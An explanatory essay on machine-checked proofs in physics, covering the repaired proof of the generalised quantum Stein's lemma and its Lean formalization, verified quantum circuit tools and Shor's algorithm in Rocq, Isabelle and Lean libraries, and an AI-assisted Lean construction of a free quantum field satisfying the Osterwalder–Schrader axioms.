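Brandão and Plenio published a proof of the generalised quantum Stein's lemma in 2010. In *On a gap in the proof of the generalised quantum Stein's lemma* (2022), Berta and colleagues, including Brandão and Plenio, reported that the proof was wrong. They traced the problem to the proof of one lemma, which was used to prove a second lemma that the main result depended on. The main result could still be true, but nobody had a proof of it, so the theory of reversible resources rested on an unproven statement. Some related results had seemed to depend on the first lemma but did not. The first proof that the measure squashed entanglement detects every entangled state did depend on it, but could be repaired.

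A proof has to show that no test beats the rate on the right-hand side and that some test achieves it. *Generalized Quantum Stein's Lemma* (2024), an early attempt at a repair, locates the gap in the second half, known as the direct part. Gao and Rahaman (2024), in *Generalized Stein's lemma and asymptotic equipartition property for subalgebra entropies*, prove the lemma for a restricted class of alternatives and mention an "enormous effort" to resolve the problem. Two independent proofs of the full statement appeared in August 2024, one by Lami and the other by Hayashi and Yamasaki (2024), in *Generalized Quantum Stein's Lemma and Second Law of Quantum Resource Theories*.

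Hayashi and Yamasaki prove the direct part by repeated improvement. They start with a sequence of alternative states, one for each n, and calculate two rates, R₁ and R₂, from it. They want a sequence for which the gap R₂ − R₁ is as small as one likes. A key lemma turns any sequence into another whose gap is smaller by a fixed factor. If the factor were 0.9, applying the lemma 44 times would reduce a gap of 1 to less than 0.01.

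The lemma now looks secure for reasons unrelated to Lean. *The regularized channel Rényi divergence is continuous* (2026) reports that other researchers have also closed the original gap, and adds an alternative proof. *Generalised quantum Stein's lemma more robust than ever* (2026) extends the result using Hayashi and Yamasaki's central ideas, but applies the shrinking step only once, in a proof by contradiction.

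### What Lean checked

Meiburg and colleagues chose Hayashi and Yamasaki's proof because Lami's uses infinite-dimensional spaces, which Mathlib covers less. They formalized the main definitions, lemmas and theorems of the paper's first half almost one for one. They left out the second half, which derives the second law. By October 2025 their library, Lean-QuantumInfo, had over 1,000 theorems and 15,000 lines of code.

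They found no serious error, but the written proof was imprecise in several places, two of which involve infinity. Relative entropy can be infinite, as with the two-headed coin, and infinite quantities do not cancel, so a + ∞ = b + ∞ does not imply that a = b. At one point Hayashi and Yamasaki subtract one relative entropy from another as though both were finite. Meiburg and colleagues rearranged the algebra to use only sums. The other slip is in the repeated improvement, which is supposed to work from any starting sequence. If R₂ is infinite at the start, nine tenths of the gap is still infinite, however many rounds follow. The proof must first show that some sequence has a finite R₂, which is easy in this setting.

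A third passage gives the wrong reason for a true claim. The proof needs a state in the set that attains the minimum relative entropy, and Hayashi and Yamasaki justify this by the existence of a full-rank state. That assumption is unnecessary for this step. The minimum is attained because the set is compact and relative entropy is lower semicontinuous, meaning that it can drop suddenly in a limit but cannot jump upwards. Lean helps with such cases because it warns about unused hypotheses.

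The slips with infinity came to light only because of how the formalizers defined relative entropy. Functions in Lean, as in Isabelle, always return something, and Mathlib often returns zero where the proper answer is undefined (one divided by zero is zero, for instance). This does no harm inside a proof, but it can change the meaning of a statement. In the test for entanglement, Sₙ includes pure unentangled states, whose relative entropy from any other state is infinite. If the definition returned zero instead, the minimum would always be zero. The right side of the lemma would then be zero too, and the lemma would be false for any source whose entanglement a test can detect at an exponential rate. Meiburg and colleagues allowed relative entropy to be infinite, which made the algebra harder but preserved the lemma's meaning.

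They also had to define a resource theory, since published definitions disagree and none was precise enough for Lean. If Alice and Bob share two qubits, they could hold one each, or Alice could hold both. The state space has the same dimension in both cases, but the cases differ in which states count as entangled between them, so the code has to record who holds each qubit. The formal version is slightly narrower than the original because it requires every theory to include a trivial system of dimension one. Without that system, the zeroth power of a state is undefined, and much of Mathlib's machinery for powers doesn't work.

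The proof was not complete in October 2025. Lean lets an author mark a statement with the word `sorry` and use it without proof, and Meiburg and colleagues still relied on four groups of facts that they describe as extremely standard:

- the data processing inequality, which says that no physical operation makes two states easier to tell apart;
- the additivity of relative entropy over independent systems, and its lower semicontinuity;
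- the continuity of a family of related quantities, the sandwiched Rényi relative entropies, in the parameter that labels them;
- a counterpart of Pythagoras' theorem for relative entropy, which applies to an operation called pinching.

They expected to prove these standard facts within a few months. Specialists don't doubt any of them, so the missing proofs hardly weaken the case for the lemma. Still, the history of this theorem is a reason for some caution about standard facts. Before 2022, someone formalizing the second law of entanglement could reasonably have assumed the generalized Stein's lemma without proving it.

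### What two papers can show about the rest

Experts had already found the gap in the Stein proof by reading it, and others had filled it, so Lean confirmed a repair that people had good reason to believe. In the Higgs case, formalization exposed the problem. Brandão and Plenio's theorem was true although their proof was faulty, whereas the 2006 stability theorem was itself false.

Tooby-Smith believes this is the first non-trivial error that formalization has uncovered in a research-level physics paper, and worries that many other papers may contain errors too. The 2006 paper was one of the first anyone tried this on, and Tooby-Smith had picked it because it looked easy to formalize and unlikely to be wrong.

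One false theorem in two papers is weak statistical evidence of how common such errors are. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the error rate runs from 1.3 to 98.7 per cent, which excludes very little. The result does count against the view that such errors are extremely rare. If only one paper in a thousand contained one, the chance of finding one in the first two papers tested would be 0.2 per cent, and in the first ten about 1 per cent.

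Even these figures assume a random sample, and neither paper was chosen at random. Tooby-Smith chose a paper that looked safe, which makes the failure more significant. Meiburg and colleagues chose a proof that specialists had checked unusually carefully, so its success is weak evidence about ordinary papers. Reporting may also be biased, since a formalization that finds a false theorem is publishable on its own, while one that finds no errors may just be added to a library.

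It also depends on what counts as "such an error". Faulty arguments for true statements seem to be much more common than false theorems. Schmoetten and colleagues found several in Schutz's axioms for spacetime, and the results held once they had repaired the axioms and proofs. Mathematicians report the same pattern. Zeilberger (2026) learned from a collection of formalized papers released by Google DeepMind that the proof of one of his lemmas was unsound, though easy to fix. He thinks the referees probably missed the error because they believed the statement, which was correct, and read a little too quickly.

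Other evidence from mathematics is more reassuring. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, used AI agents to compare parts of that proof with the papers behind it. The formal and published versions often differed, but none of the differences Asher investigated established an error in the literature. However, those papers are among the most closely read in modern mathematics, so they are a poor guide to a typical article on Higgs potentials. Xena reports that OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers in October 2026 had led to three retractions by mid-November, all because of a sign error and all among the papers without Lean code. That number is low, but it includes only mistakes noticed in the first month, and AI systems make different mistakes from physicists.

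Physicists do find errors without a proof assistant. In *Erratum*, Maniatis and Nachtmann (2015) withdrew the method they had used to find the stationary points of J₄ on a boundary in their paper on three Higgs doublets. But errors aren't always found quickly, even in important or highly cited papers. The Stein proof stood for twelve years while other results were built on it. The stability theorem stood for twenty, perhaps because most people who cited the paper never needed the marginal case. Formalization is useful here because it requires the cases nobody needs to be checked as carefully as the rest.

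A successful formalization is harder to interpret than a counterexample. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, warn that an AI system can produce a valid Lean proof of a theorem while departing from the written proof it was supposed to translate. The theorem is then proved, but the written proof may still be wrong. Meiburg and colleagues avoided this problem by following the paper lemma by lemma and recording where they had to depart from it. Estimating how often physics papers are wrong would require similar records for a random sample of papers, including those in which no errors were found.

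## Quantum circuits and programs with machine-checked proofs

The Lean proof of the Stein lemma uses only finite-dimensional spaces, which are enough for most of quantum computing. Two complex numbers describe a quantum bit, or qubit, and 2ⁿ describe n qubits. A 2ⁿ × 2ⁿ matrix describes a circuit that acts on n qubits. Proofs about circuits are therefore mostly finite algebra, without the infinite-dimensional analysis that complicates much of quantum mechanics.

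Quantum programs are also hard to test, which gave people a practical reason to formalize them early. Peng, Hietala and colleagues (2022) explain in *A Formally Certified End-to-End Implementation of Shor's Factorization Algorithm* that inspecting a program's intermediate state can change it. The outputs are random samples, and the resources needed to simulate a circuit on an ordinary computer generally grow exponentially with the number of qubits. By 2015 Boender and colleagues had checked quantum teleportation in Rocq. Liu, Li and colleagues (2016) then presented what they believed to be the first theorem prover for quantum programs, built on Isabelle, in *A Theorem Prover for Quantum Hoare Logic and Its Applications*.

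### Two gates and an entangled pair

The state of a qubit is a pair of complex numbers (α, β) with |α|² + |β|² = 1. Measuring the qubit gives 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|². The measurement leaves the qubit in the matching state, (1, 0) or (0, 1), so measuring again gives the same result.

A gate multiplies the state by a matrix that must be unitary, meaning that its conjugate transpose is its inverse. A unitary matrix preserves the length of every vector, which keeps the total probability at 1. *Certified Quantum Computation in Isabelle/HOL* (Bordg, Lachnitt and He, 2020) describes the library *Isabelle Marries Dirac*, which also includes a proof of the converse, that every square matrix that preserves the length of all vectors is unitary.

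The state of two qubits is a list of four numbers, one for each of the outcomes 00, 01, 10 and 11. The following circuit starts with both qubits at 0. The Hadamard gate, H, puts the first qubit into an equal superposition of 0 and 1. The controlled-NOT gate, CNOT, then flips the second qubit if the first is 1, which swaps the last two numbers.

```
start              (1,    0, 0,    0)
H on first qubit   (1/√2, 0, 1/√2, 0)
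CNOT               (1/√2, 0, 0,    1/√2)
```

Measuring both qubits now gives 00 half the time and 11 half the time. The qubits form a Bell pair and are entangled, which means that neither has a state of its own. Suppose they had the separate states (a, b) and (c, d). The state of the pair would be (ac, ad, bc, bd), and ad would have to be zero because the measurement never gives 01. Then a or d would be zero, so ac or bd would be zero too. But neither is zero, because 00 and 11 both occur. Bordg and colleagues proved this in Isabelle.

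### Circuits as programs in Rocq

The state of 30 qubits has about a billion entries, so a proof assistant cannot just multiply out a circuit's matrices. It has to handle them symbolically, preferably for any number of qubits at once. QWIRE, a circuit language embedded in Rocq in 2017, lets programmers refer to qubits by variables, as in most programming languages. Hietala, Rand and colleagues (2019), in *A Verified Optimizer for Quantum Circuits*, found that this complicated proofs. Gates on different qubits can be applied in either order, but to use that fact one must first prove that two variables do not refer to the same qubit.

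They therefore designed a simpler language, SQIR, which refers to qubits by number. The circuit above becomes `H 0; CNOT 0 1`, where the two qubits are clearly different. SQIR assigns a matrix to every program, and invalid programs such as `CNOT 0 0` get the zero matrix. Users therefore don't have to prove at each step that a program is valid. An optimizer proved to preserve a program's matrix also cannot turn a valid circuit into an invalid one, because a valid circuit's matrix is unitary and so never zero.

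An early example extends the Bell pair to n qubits by adding one CNOT for each additional qubit. Hietala and colleagues proved by induction that, for every n above zero, the circuit produces an equal superposition of the all-zeros and all-ones states. They had designed SQIR for use inside a compiler, but in *Proving Quantum Programs Correct* (2020), the same group explains that the design choices that made optimizations easy to verify also helped with verifying algorithms.

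### An optimizer with a proof

An optimizer rewrites a circuit to do the same job with fewer gates, but some optimizers have had bugs. Nam and colleagues found that an earlier optimizer by Amy and colleagues gave wrong results, and other researchers then found that Nam's did too. Hietala and colleagues wrote their optimizer, VOQC, as a set of functions in Rocq and proved that none of its optimizations changes what a circuit does.

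One of its rewrite rules uses X, the gate that flips a qubit:

`X n; CNOT m n ≡ CNOT m n; X n`

Qubit m controls whether the CNOT flips qubit n, and the rule allows an X gate, which also flips qubit n, to move past the CNOT. If qubit m is 0, the CNOT does nothing and X flips qubit n. If qubit m is 1, both gates flip qubit n and the flips cancel. The order makes no difference in either case, and because gates act linearly, it makes no difference for superpositions either.

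The Rocq proof of this has to work for a register of any size, with m and n anywhere in it. It writes each gate as a product of small matrices, with identity matrices for the untouched qubits, and expands both sides until they match. It treats m < n and m > n separately. If m equals n, or either number is out of range, both sides are the zero matrix. The `gridify` tactic works through these cases automatically.

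With this rule, VOQC can change `X 1; CNOT 0 1; X 1` into `CNOT 0 1; X 1; X 1`. The two X gates then cancel, leaving only the CNOT. Other optimizations depend on the behaviour of a whole stretch of the circuit and need longer proofs. In each case, the theorem is that the optimization preserves every circuit's matrix up to an overall phase, which no measurement can detect.

Hietala and colleagues compared VOQC with unverified optimizers on 28 circuits ranging from 45 to 13,593 gates. They also counted T gates, which are especially resource-intensive on machines with error correction.

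| Optimizer | Average reduction in all gates | Average reduction in T gates |
|---|---|---|
| VOQC | 18.7% | 42.3% |
| Nam and colleagues | 26.4% | 42.3% |
| t\|ket⟩ | 10.9% | not compared |
| Qiskit (IBM) | 10.4% | not compared |
| PyZX | not compared | 43.8% |
| Amy and colleagues | not compared | 40.9% |

So verification did not make VOQC uncompetitive. It trailed Nam's optimizer mainly because it lacked some of the same techniques. On one circuit Nam's optimizer left 235 T gates and VOQC left 249, but the smaller circuit later turned out not to be equivalent to the original. (The averages exclude such cases.)

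The proof does not cover the whole program that users run. Rocq translates VOQC into the language OCaml, and another program translates circuits from OpenQASM, a standard format, into SQIR. Nobody had verified either translation. Hietala and colleagues restricted rotation angles to rational multiples of π to avoid floating-point rounding, a common source of error that the proofs do not cover.

### Shor's algorithm from end to end

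Shor's algorithm factors a number N by finding the order of a random number a, which is the smallest positive r for which aʳ leaves remainder 1 when divided by N. For N = 15 and a = 7, the powers of 7 leave remainders 7, 4, 13 and 1, so the order is 4. Halving the order gives the exponent 2, and the greatest common divisors of 7² − 1 = 48 and 7² + 1 = 50 with 15 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15.

The quantum computer is needed only to find the order r. It produces a whole number close to 2ᵐk/r, where m sets the precision and k is random. With m = 8 and r = 4, the possible results are 0, 64, 128 and 192. An ordinary computer then divides this number by 2ᵐ and looks for a simple fraction close to the quotient. For 192 it gets 192/256 = 3/4, whose denominator is the order, but for 128 it gets 1/2, which gives the wrong order, so the program has to try again.

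Researchers using Qbricks had already verified the quantum part of Shor's algorithm. Peng and colleagues verified the whole algorithm in about 14,000 lines of Rocq, including the circuits for modular multiplication, the continued-fraction step and the number theory. Where Shor's proof uses primitive roots, they used a counting argument, which they found easier to carry out in Rocq.

Their final theorem applies to any odd N that is neither prime nor a power of a prime. If L is log₂ N rounded down, the probability that t attempts all fail is at most

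(1 − 0.027/L⁴)ᵗ.

The bound is very loose. For N = 15 it guarantees a success probability of only 0.034 per cent per attempt. (The paper prints 0.17 per cent, which the formula gives for L = 2 rather than 3.) In simulations, 43.77 per cent of attempts succeeded. For a 2,048-bit number of the kind used in cryptography, the guarantee is about one success in 640 trillion attempts. The bound is loose partly because it uses a simple estimate of how many numbers below r share no factor with it. Peng and colleagues knew of a sharper estimate but thought its proof too hard to formalize. Their theorem establishes that the number of attempts needed grows only polynomially with the length of N, which is what matters in theory, but it doesn't predict the running time of a real attack.

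They also proved an upper limit on the number of gates in each attempt:

(212n² + 975n + 1031)m + 4m + m².

Here n is the number of bits in the register that holds numbers up to N. For N = 15, n is 4 and m is 8, so the limit is 66,680 gates. The actual circuits have about 22,000. For a 2,048-bit number, the limit is about 3.7 trillion gates.

Peng and colleagues give two reasons for proving a factoring program correct, even though anyone can check a factorization by multiplying. A failed check does not locate the bug, and other quantum programs, such as simulations of physical systems, may have outputs that are harder to check. This makes factoring more useful as a demonstration than as an application that needed a proof.

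The guarantee has limits even in software. Peng and colleagues assumed, without proof, that the translations from Rocq to OCaml and from SQIR to OpenQASM were correct. They also replaced exact real numbers with floating-point ones, a step VOQC had avoided, but saw no resulting errors in their tests.

In Rocq, a function called `run` calculates the probability of every measurement result from the circuit's matrix, and the program then draws a result at random with those probabilities. A quantum computer would instead supply the result directly, so the theorem assumes that its results follow the calculated probabilities. In 2022 Peng and colleagues could not test this assumption because their circuit for factoring 15 needed about 35 qubits and was too large for the quantum computers of the time, so they ran it on a simulator. Earlier experiments had factored 15 on real devices with around 5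 qubits and 20 gates, but with circuits designed for that number alone.

### A library and a program logic in Isabelle

*Isabelle Marries Dirac* is more like a textbook than a compiler. It covers quantum teleportation and two early quantum algorithms, and it proves the no-cloning theorem, that no quantum operation can copy an unknown state. According to the survey *Formal Verification of Quantum Programs* (2021), the comparable tools did not prove this theorem explicitly, although it follows from their definitions of states and operations.

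The Bell pair gives a short proof that no gate can copy every qubit state. A copying gate would take a qubit and a blank one, and leave both in the first qubit's state. If the blank qubit is 0, CNOT copies 0 and 1 correctly, since it takes 00 to 00 and 10 to 11. But if the first qubit is in an equal superposition of 0 and 1, the result is a Bell pair, and measuring it gives only 00 or 11. Two copies would be independent, so measuring them would give 00, 01, 10 and 11 equally often. Gates are linear, so any gate that copies 0 and 1 correctly must turn this superposition into a Bell pair.

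The library's general definition of entanglement wrongly depends on how the qubits are numbered. It counts a state as entangled if the row of qubits cannot be cut at any point into two parts with separate states. A Bell pair with an unrelated third qubit therefore counts as entangled if the third qubit sits between the other two, but not if it comes first, because the row can then be cut after it. Physicists would call the state entangled in both cases. The definition is correct for two qubits, which is the case that the theorem about the Bell pair needs.

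The other main approach in Isabelle uses a logic for reasoning about programs. Ordinary Hoare logic, invented in the 1960s, uses statements written {P} S {Q}, which mean that if P holds before program S runs and S finishes, then Q holds afterwards. In quantum Hoare logic, P and Q are matrices with eigenvalues between 0 and 1, and a state satisfies them to some degree. If P represents a test of whether two qubits are in the state 00, for example, the degree is the probability of passing. If S always finishes, {P} S {Q} means that the output satisfies Q to at least the degree that the input satisfied P.

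The rule for a gate with matrix U is

{U†QU} apply U {Q},

where U† is the conjugate transpose of U. Users apply it backwards from the result they want. Let Q test for a Bell pair. The rule for CNOT turns Q into a test for the state after the Hadamard gate, (1/√2, 0, 1/√2, 0). The rule for H turns that into a test for 00. So the two-gate program takes an input that would pass the test for 00 with probability 0.99 to an output that passes the test for a Bell pair with probability at least 0.99.

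The last step in a proof is to compare the condition that these rules produce with the condition in the specification, by showing that the difference between two matrices has no negative eigenvalues. The 2016 prover used a Python program outside Isabelle's kernel for this check, so users had to trust that program as well. In *Quantum Hoare Logic*, an entry in the Archive of Formal Proofs, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2019) proved in Isabelle that the logic's rules are sound, meaning that they prove only true statements, and complete, meaning that they can prove every true statement. They then used the rules to verify Grover's search algorithm.

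### Matrices and operators in Lean

Lean users came to quantum computing later but produced a lot in 2025 and 2026, often with AI's help. Yin and colleagues list a version of Shor's algorithm aimed at two widely used cryptographic systems, RSA-2048 and P-256, and an end-to-end treatment of quantum error correction. Two of the four people who wrote the latter also worked on the Rocq proof of Shor's algorithm. Yin and colleagues also list a machine-verified proof that settled an open conjecture in quantum optimization.

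They also found a weak formal statement in a benchmark of quantum algorithms. The statement is supposed to be about phase estimation, the procedure at the centre of Shor's algorithm, but it never constructs the circuit and takes its behaviour as a hypothesis. The corresponding theorem in SQIR is about an explicit sequence of gates.

*Lean-Quantum* (Kasaura, Tsukamoto and colleagues, 2026) instead defines a quantum system as any finite-dimensional complex Hilbert space, and an operator as a linear map from that space to itself. A matrix represents an operator in a chosen basis, a set of reference states such as 0 and 1. Defining operators as matrices is equivalent on paper, but in Lean, theorems about matrices include their dimensions and basis even when the argument depends on neither.

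Some operations on operators depend on the choice of basis. One is transposition, which exchanges the rows and columns of a matrix. In the usual basis, transposing the projection onto the qubit state (1, i)/√2 gives the projection onto (1, −i)/√2, a state that a measurement can distinguish perfectly from the first. In a basis that includes (1, i)/√2 itself, transposition leaves the projection unchanged. Lean-Quantum therefore requires the user to name a basis when transposing, but not when taking a trace, which is the same in every basis.

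Mathlib's general theorems about spectra and functions of operators also apply directly to these operators. Kasaura and colleagues used them to prove the data processing inequality, which the Lean proof of the Stein lemma had assumed. But the general setting required extra work. Many of Mathlib's theorems are about continuous linear maps. Every linear map on a finite-dimensional space is continuous, but Lean treats linear maps and continuous linear maps as different types, so Kasaura and colleagues had to write a translation between them. Yin and colleagues, who also wanted an abstract treatment, had to alter 24 files of Mathlib to define an inner product for registers of many systems. Matrix libraries can require similar work. Bordg and colleagues wanted to reuse an existing formalization of the tensor product, but it used an older definition of matrices, so they had to write a translation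 too.

Matrices seem better for circuits, since an instruction to flip one qubit if another is 1 makes sense only after someone has decided which states count as 0 and 1. Operators avoid a lot of irrelevant detail in theorems about all quantum systems.

### Ideal gates and real devices

The Rocq and Isabelle circuit theorems described above concern ideal gates. Two X gates in a row have the same matrix as no gates at all, so the two programs are equivalent in Rocq. They behave differently on a device because each gate is another opportunity for error. Such differences between circuits proved equivalent are the main reason to run VOQC.

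If each gate fails independently with probability 0.1 per cent, the two-gate circuit for a Bell pair runs without a fault 99.8 per cent of the time, a 20-gate circuit 98 per cent of the time, and the verified 22,000-gate circuit that factors 15 about 3 times in 10 billion. The theorem about the factoring circuit's success probability would still be true, but its assumption about the measurement results would not hold.

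Some facts about hardware do enter the proofs. On many devices, only certain pairs of qubits can interact. VOQC takes a map of these pairs as input and inserts gates that move qubits next to each other. It comes with a proof that the resulting circuit uses only pairs on the map, but someone still has to check that the map matches the chip.

Noise requires a richer description of states. A density matrix can represent a qubit that is in one of several states with given probabilities, and SQIR already uses density matrices for programs that include measurement. A noisy process is then a channel, a map that takes density matrices to density matrices even when it acts on only part of an entangled system. If ρ is the density matrix of a qubit, a channel that flips the qubit with probability p takes ρ to

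(1 − p)ρ + p XρX.

Lean-Quantum includes a general theory of channels and a proof that every channel can be written as a sum like this one. With such definitions one can prove theorems about noisy circuits. Some variants of quantum Hoare logic also have rules for bounding the error in a program's output.

These theorems depend on the type of noise. If the last amplitude of a Bell pair, 1/√2, changes sign with probability 1/2, measuring both qubits still always gives 00 or 11, so this simple test doesn't detect the noise. But the qubits are no longer entangled, and their density matrix is the same as if someone had tossed a coin to choose between preparing 00 and 11.

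Error correction has the same dependence. The simplest code stores one qubit in three, by turning (α, β) into a superposition of 000 and 111 with the same coefficients. If one of the three flips, comparing them in pairs reveals which, without revealing α or β. The claim that the code can correct any single flip is an exact statement about matrices and well suited to a proof assistant. If each qubit flips independently with probability 1 per cent, the code fails only when at least two flip, which happens with probability about 0.03 per cent. This calculation assumes that the gates doing the correction are perfect. The code also does not protect against the change of sign described above; correcting that as well requires a larger code.

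Errors need not be independent either. A badly calibrated X gate might rotate the qubit by 181 degrees instead of 180. A single use gives the wrong bit less than once in 10,000 measurements. After 100 uses the qubit should be back where it started, but the extra rotation has added up to 100 degrees, and a measurement gives the wrong bit 59 per cent of the time. A proof based on independent errors of the same size would put the risk below 1 per cent.

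## A quantum field theory built in Lean

The state of n qubits is a finite list of 2ⁿ numbers, but a field has a value at every point of space, so no finite list can describe its state, and infinities appear in even the simplest calculations. *Formalization of QFT* (Douglas, Hoback and colleagues, 2026) constructs one of the simplest quantum fields in Lean and proves that it satisfies a standard set of axioms. The field's particles have a positive mass m and are free, meaning that they do not interact. Physlib's proof of Wick's theorem also deals with free particles, but it assumes conditions on the field operators without constructing a field that meets them.

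### From the path integral to a probability measure

A relativistic quantum field theory needs a space of states, an operator for the energy, and field operators from which physicists can calculate measurable quantities. The Wightman axioms require that observers in relative motion agree on the laws, that measurements no light signal could connect do not affect each other, and that there is a state of lowest energy, called the vacuum. The averages of products of fields in the vacuum determine the masses of the particles and what happens when they collide.

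Physicists often calculate these averages with a path integral, which adds up contributions from every possible configuration of the field. A change of variable that makes time imaginary turns spacetime into ordinary Euclidean space with four dimensions, and gives each configuration φ of the free field a positive weight:

dμ(φ) = e^(−S(φ)) ∏ₓ dφ(x), where S(φ) = ½ ∫ ((∂φ)² + m²φ²) d⁴x.

The exponential gives more weight to fields that stay small and vary slowly. The product over all points x is supposed to measure volume in the space of configurations, but no suitable volume exists in infinitely many dimensions. In n dimensions, a cube of side 1 contains 2ⁿ cubes of side ½, all with the same volume. In infinitely many dimensions it contains infinitely many of them, so its volume is infinite unless the small cubes have volume zero. The formula is therefore not a definition, even though physicists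 know how to get correct answers from it.

One remedy is to replace space by a grid with finitely many points, where the formula becomes an ordinary integral, and then to shrink the spacing. Someone still has to prove that the results converge, and the grid breaks the rotational symmetry that the final theory should have. Douglas and colleagues instead specified the measure through its covariance, the average of φ(x)φ(y) for two points a distance r apart:

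C(r) = m K₁(mr) / (4π²r).

K₁ is a Bessel function. For m = 1, the covariance rises from about 0.00000005 at a distance of 10 to 0.015 at a distance of 1 and 253 at a distance of 0.01. It grows without limit as the points approach each other, so φ(x)² has an infinite average and the field cannot have a definite value at a point.

Averages over a region do make sense. A generalized function assigns a number φ(f) to each smooth test function f, and one can picture φ(f) as the field averaged with f as the weight. Its variance is finite:

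C(f, f) = ∬ f(x) C(|x − y|) f(y) d⁴x d⁴y.

If a number X follows a bell curve with mean zero and variance σ², the average of e^(iX) is e^(−σ²/2). Requiring this of φ(f) for every test function gives the characteristic functional of the field,

χ(f) = average of e^(iφ(f)) = e^(−C(f, f)/2).

This formula specifies what the averages should be, but does not guarantee that any probability measure produces them. Minlos' theorem guarantees this if the space of test functions is "nuclear" and χ is continuous, equals 1 when f = 0, and is positive definite, which means that Σ cᵢc̄ⱼ χ(fᵢ − fⱼ) is never negative for any test functions fᵢ and complex numbers cᵢ. Exactly one probability measure on the generalized functions then has χ as its characteristic functional.

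Nuclearity keeps the probability from escaping to infinity. For example, suppose that a random field is a sum of standard waves with independent coefficients c₀, c₁, c₂ and so on, each of variance 1. The field can't be an ordinary square-integrable function, because Σcₙ² would have to be finite and it is infinite with probability 1. A generalized function only needs the coefficients to grow no faster than some power of n. The sum of cₙ²/(1 + n)² has an average of π²/6, so it is finite with probability 1, and the field is therefore a generalized function.

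### The five axioms

Osterwalder and Schrader found conditions under which Euclidean averages come from a quantum theory that satisfies the Wightman axioms. Douglas and colleagues used a version by James Glimm and Arthur Jaffe, which consists of five conditions on χ and its measure:

- OS0, analyticity. For complex numbers z₁ to zₙ, χ(z₁f₁ + … + zₙfₙ) equals a power series in them that converges everywhere. Differentiating it gives the averages of products of fields.
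- OS1, regularity. χ(f) cannot grow too fast as f grows. For the free field, the bound is exp(c(‖f‖₁ + ‖f‖₂²)) with c = 1/(2m²), where the two norms are the integral of |f| and the square root of the integral of |f|².
- OS2, Euclidean invariance. Shifting, rotating or reflecting f leaves χ(f) unchanged. This holds because C depends only on distance.
- OS3, reflection positivity. Take a quantity that depends on the field at positive times, and multiply it by the complex conjugate of its mirror image at negative times. The average of the product is never negative.
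- OS4, ergodicity. Averaging a quantity over longer and longer times gives its average over all configurations. This makes the vacuum unique.

The last axiom excludes, for example, a universe in which a coin toss decides once and for all whether the particles have mass 1 or mass 2. Such a mixture satisfies the other four axioms, but an observer averaging over time would see only one of the two masses.

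A field that is zero everywhere with probability 1 satisfies all five axioms, so Douglas and colleagues included a separate proof that the correlations of their field are not trivial. Without that proof, a reader who checked only the axioms could not have told whether the field formalized in Lean was trivial.

### Reflection positivity

In the quantum theory that Osterwalder and Schrader reconstruct, a quantity that depends on the field at positive times becomes a state. The average in OS3 is the squared length of that state. Quantum mechanics calculates probabilities from squared lengths, so a negative squared length would make no sense.

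The condition is easiest to understand for a field with no spatial dimensions, which is a single value φ(t) that varies with time. A quantum oscillator of frequency ω has the covariance e^(−ω|s − t|)/2ω. Consider the quantity aφ(s) + bφ(t), where s and t are positive. The mirror image of s is −s, which is a distance s + t from t, and e^(−ω(s + t)) is the product of e^(−ωs) and e^(−ωt). The average in OS3 is therefore

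(a e^(−ωs) + b e^(−ωt))² / 2ω,

which is a square and cannot be negative. The covariance e^(−(s − t)²) also belongs to a perfectly good random function. But for φ(0.5) − 6φ(1), it gives 0.368 − 1.265 + 0.659 = −0.238. No quantum theory lies behind that function.

In four dimensions, OS3 concerns sums of exponentials of the field. Let θ be reflection in time, and let f₁ to fₙ be test functions that vanish except at positive times. The claim to prove is that Σ cᵢcⱼ χ(fᵢ − θfⱼ) ≥ 0. Because χ is the exponential of a quadratic expression, each term splits into three factors:

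χ(fᵢ − θfⱼ) = χ(fᵢ) χ(fⱼ) e^(Rᵢⱼ), where Rᵢⱼ = C(θfᵢ, fⱼ).

Absorbing the first two factors into the coefficients leaves the matrix with entries e^(Rᵢⱼ). By a theorem of Schur, the entry-by-entry product of two positive semidefinite matrices is positive semidefinite. Since e^R = 1 + R + R²/2 + …, it is enough to show that R is positive semidefinite. The sum Σ cᵢcⱼRᵢⱼ equals C(θf, f), where f = Σ cᵢfᵢ, so the axiom reduces to C(θf, f) ≥ 0.

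The textbook proof writes the covariance as a sum of waves. A wave has a time component k₀ and three spatial components, p, and its weight is 1/(k₀² + p² + m²). Integrating over k₀ first gives (π/ω)e^(−ω(s + t)), with ω = √(p² + m²). This is the oscillator's covariance again, with a different frequency for each p. Changing the order of the remaining integrals then gives, up to a positive constant,

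C(θf, f) = ∫ (1/ω) |∫ f̂(t, p) e^(−ωt) dt|² d³p ≥ 0,

where f̂(t, p) is the part of f at time t that varies in space like the wave p.

Lean would not accept the change of order. Fubini's theorem allows it only if the integral of the absolute value converges. Here the absolute value is 1/(k₀² + p² + m²), and its integral over all waves diverges. The original integral is finite only because its oscillations cancel. The condition matters in a proof about signs because, without it, changing the order can change the sign of the result. For example, the integral of (x² − y²)/(x² + y²)² over the unit square is π/4 in one order and −π/4 in the other.

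The repair introduces an extra variable s through the identity

1/(k₀² + p² + m²) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−s(k₀² + p² + m²)) ds.

For each fixed s, the waves now decay quickly, so only small values of s could make the integral diverge. The proof uses the fact that f is smooth and vanishes up to time zero, so it grows at most linearly just after time zero. With this bound, the two integrals over time contribute s², the integral over k₀ contributes s^(−1/2), and the integral over p contributes s^(−3/2). These powers cancel, leaving the integral of e^(−sm²) over s, which is 1/m². If f could jump to a nonzero value at time zero, the time integrals would contribute only s, leaving e^(−sm²)/s, whose integral is infinite. Because the full integral converges absolutely, Fubini's theorem applies, and integrating over s recovers the textbook formula.

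### Nine months and three borrowed theorems

Douglas and Hoback began in July 2025 by giving an informal outline to two language models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5. The resulting Lean code was poor, though it suggested some useful definitions. They then wrote the basic definitions and the axioms by hand and left most of the proofs to coding assistants, whose improvement over the nine months they found striking. The biggest single jump came with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In February 2026 it proved Bochner's theorem, the finite-dimensional counterpart of Minlos' theorem, in two days and almost without help. Historically, a single page of a textbook has taken about a week to formalize. (Douglas and colleagues call the project medium-sized and give no line count.)

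When an agent could not finish a proof, the researchers asked it to propose a simpler lemma that would be enough to complete it. They declared the lemma as an axiom, had other models and a human check that it was plausible, and left its proof for later. They also tested some of these lemmas numerically to catch false ones. The agents proposed fewer false lemmas when asked for general statements that might appear in a textbook.

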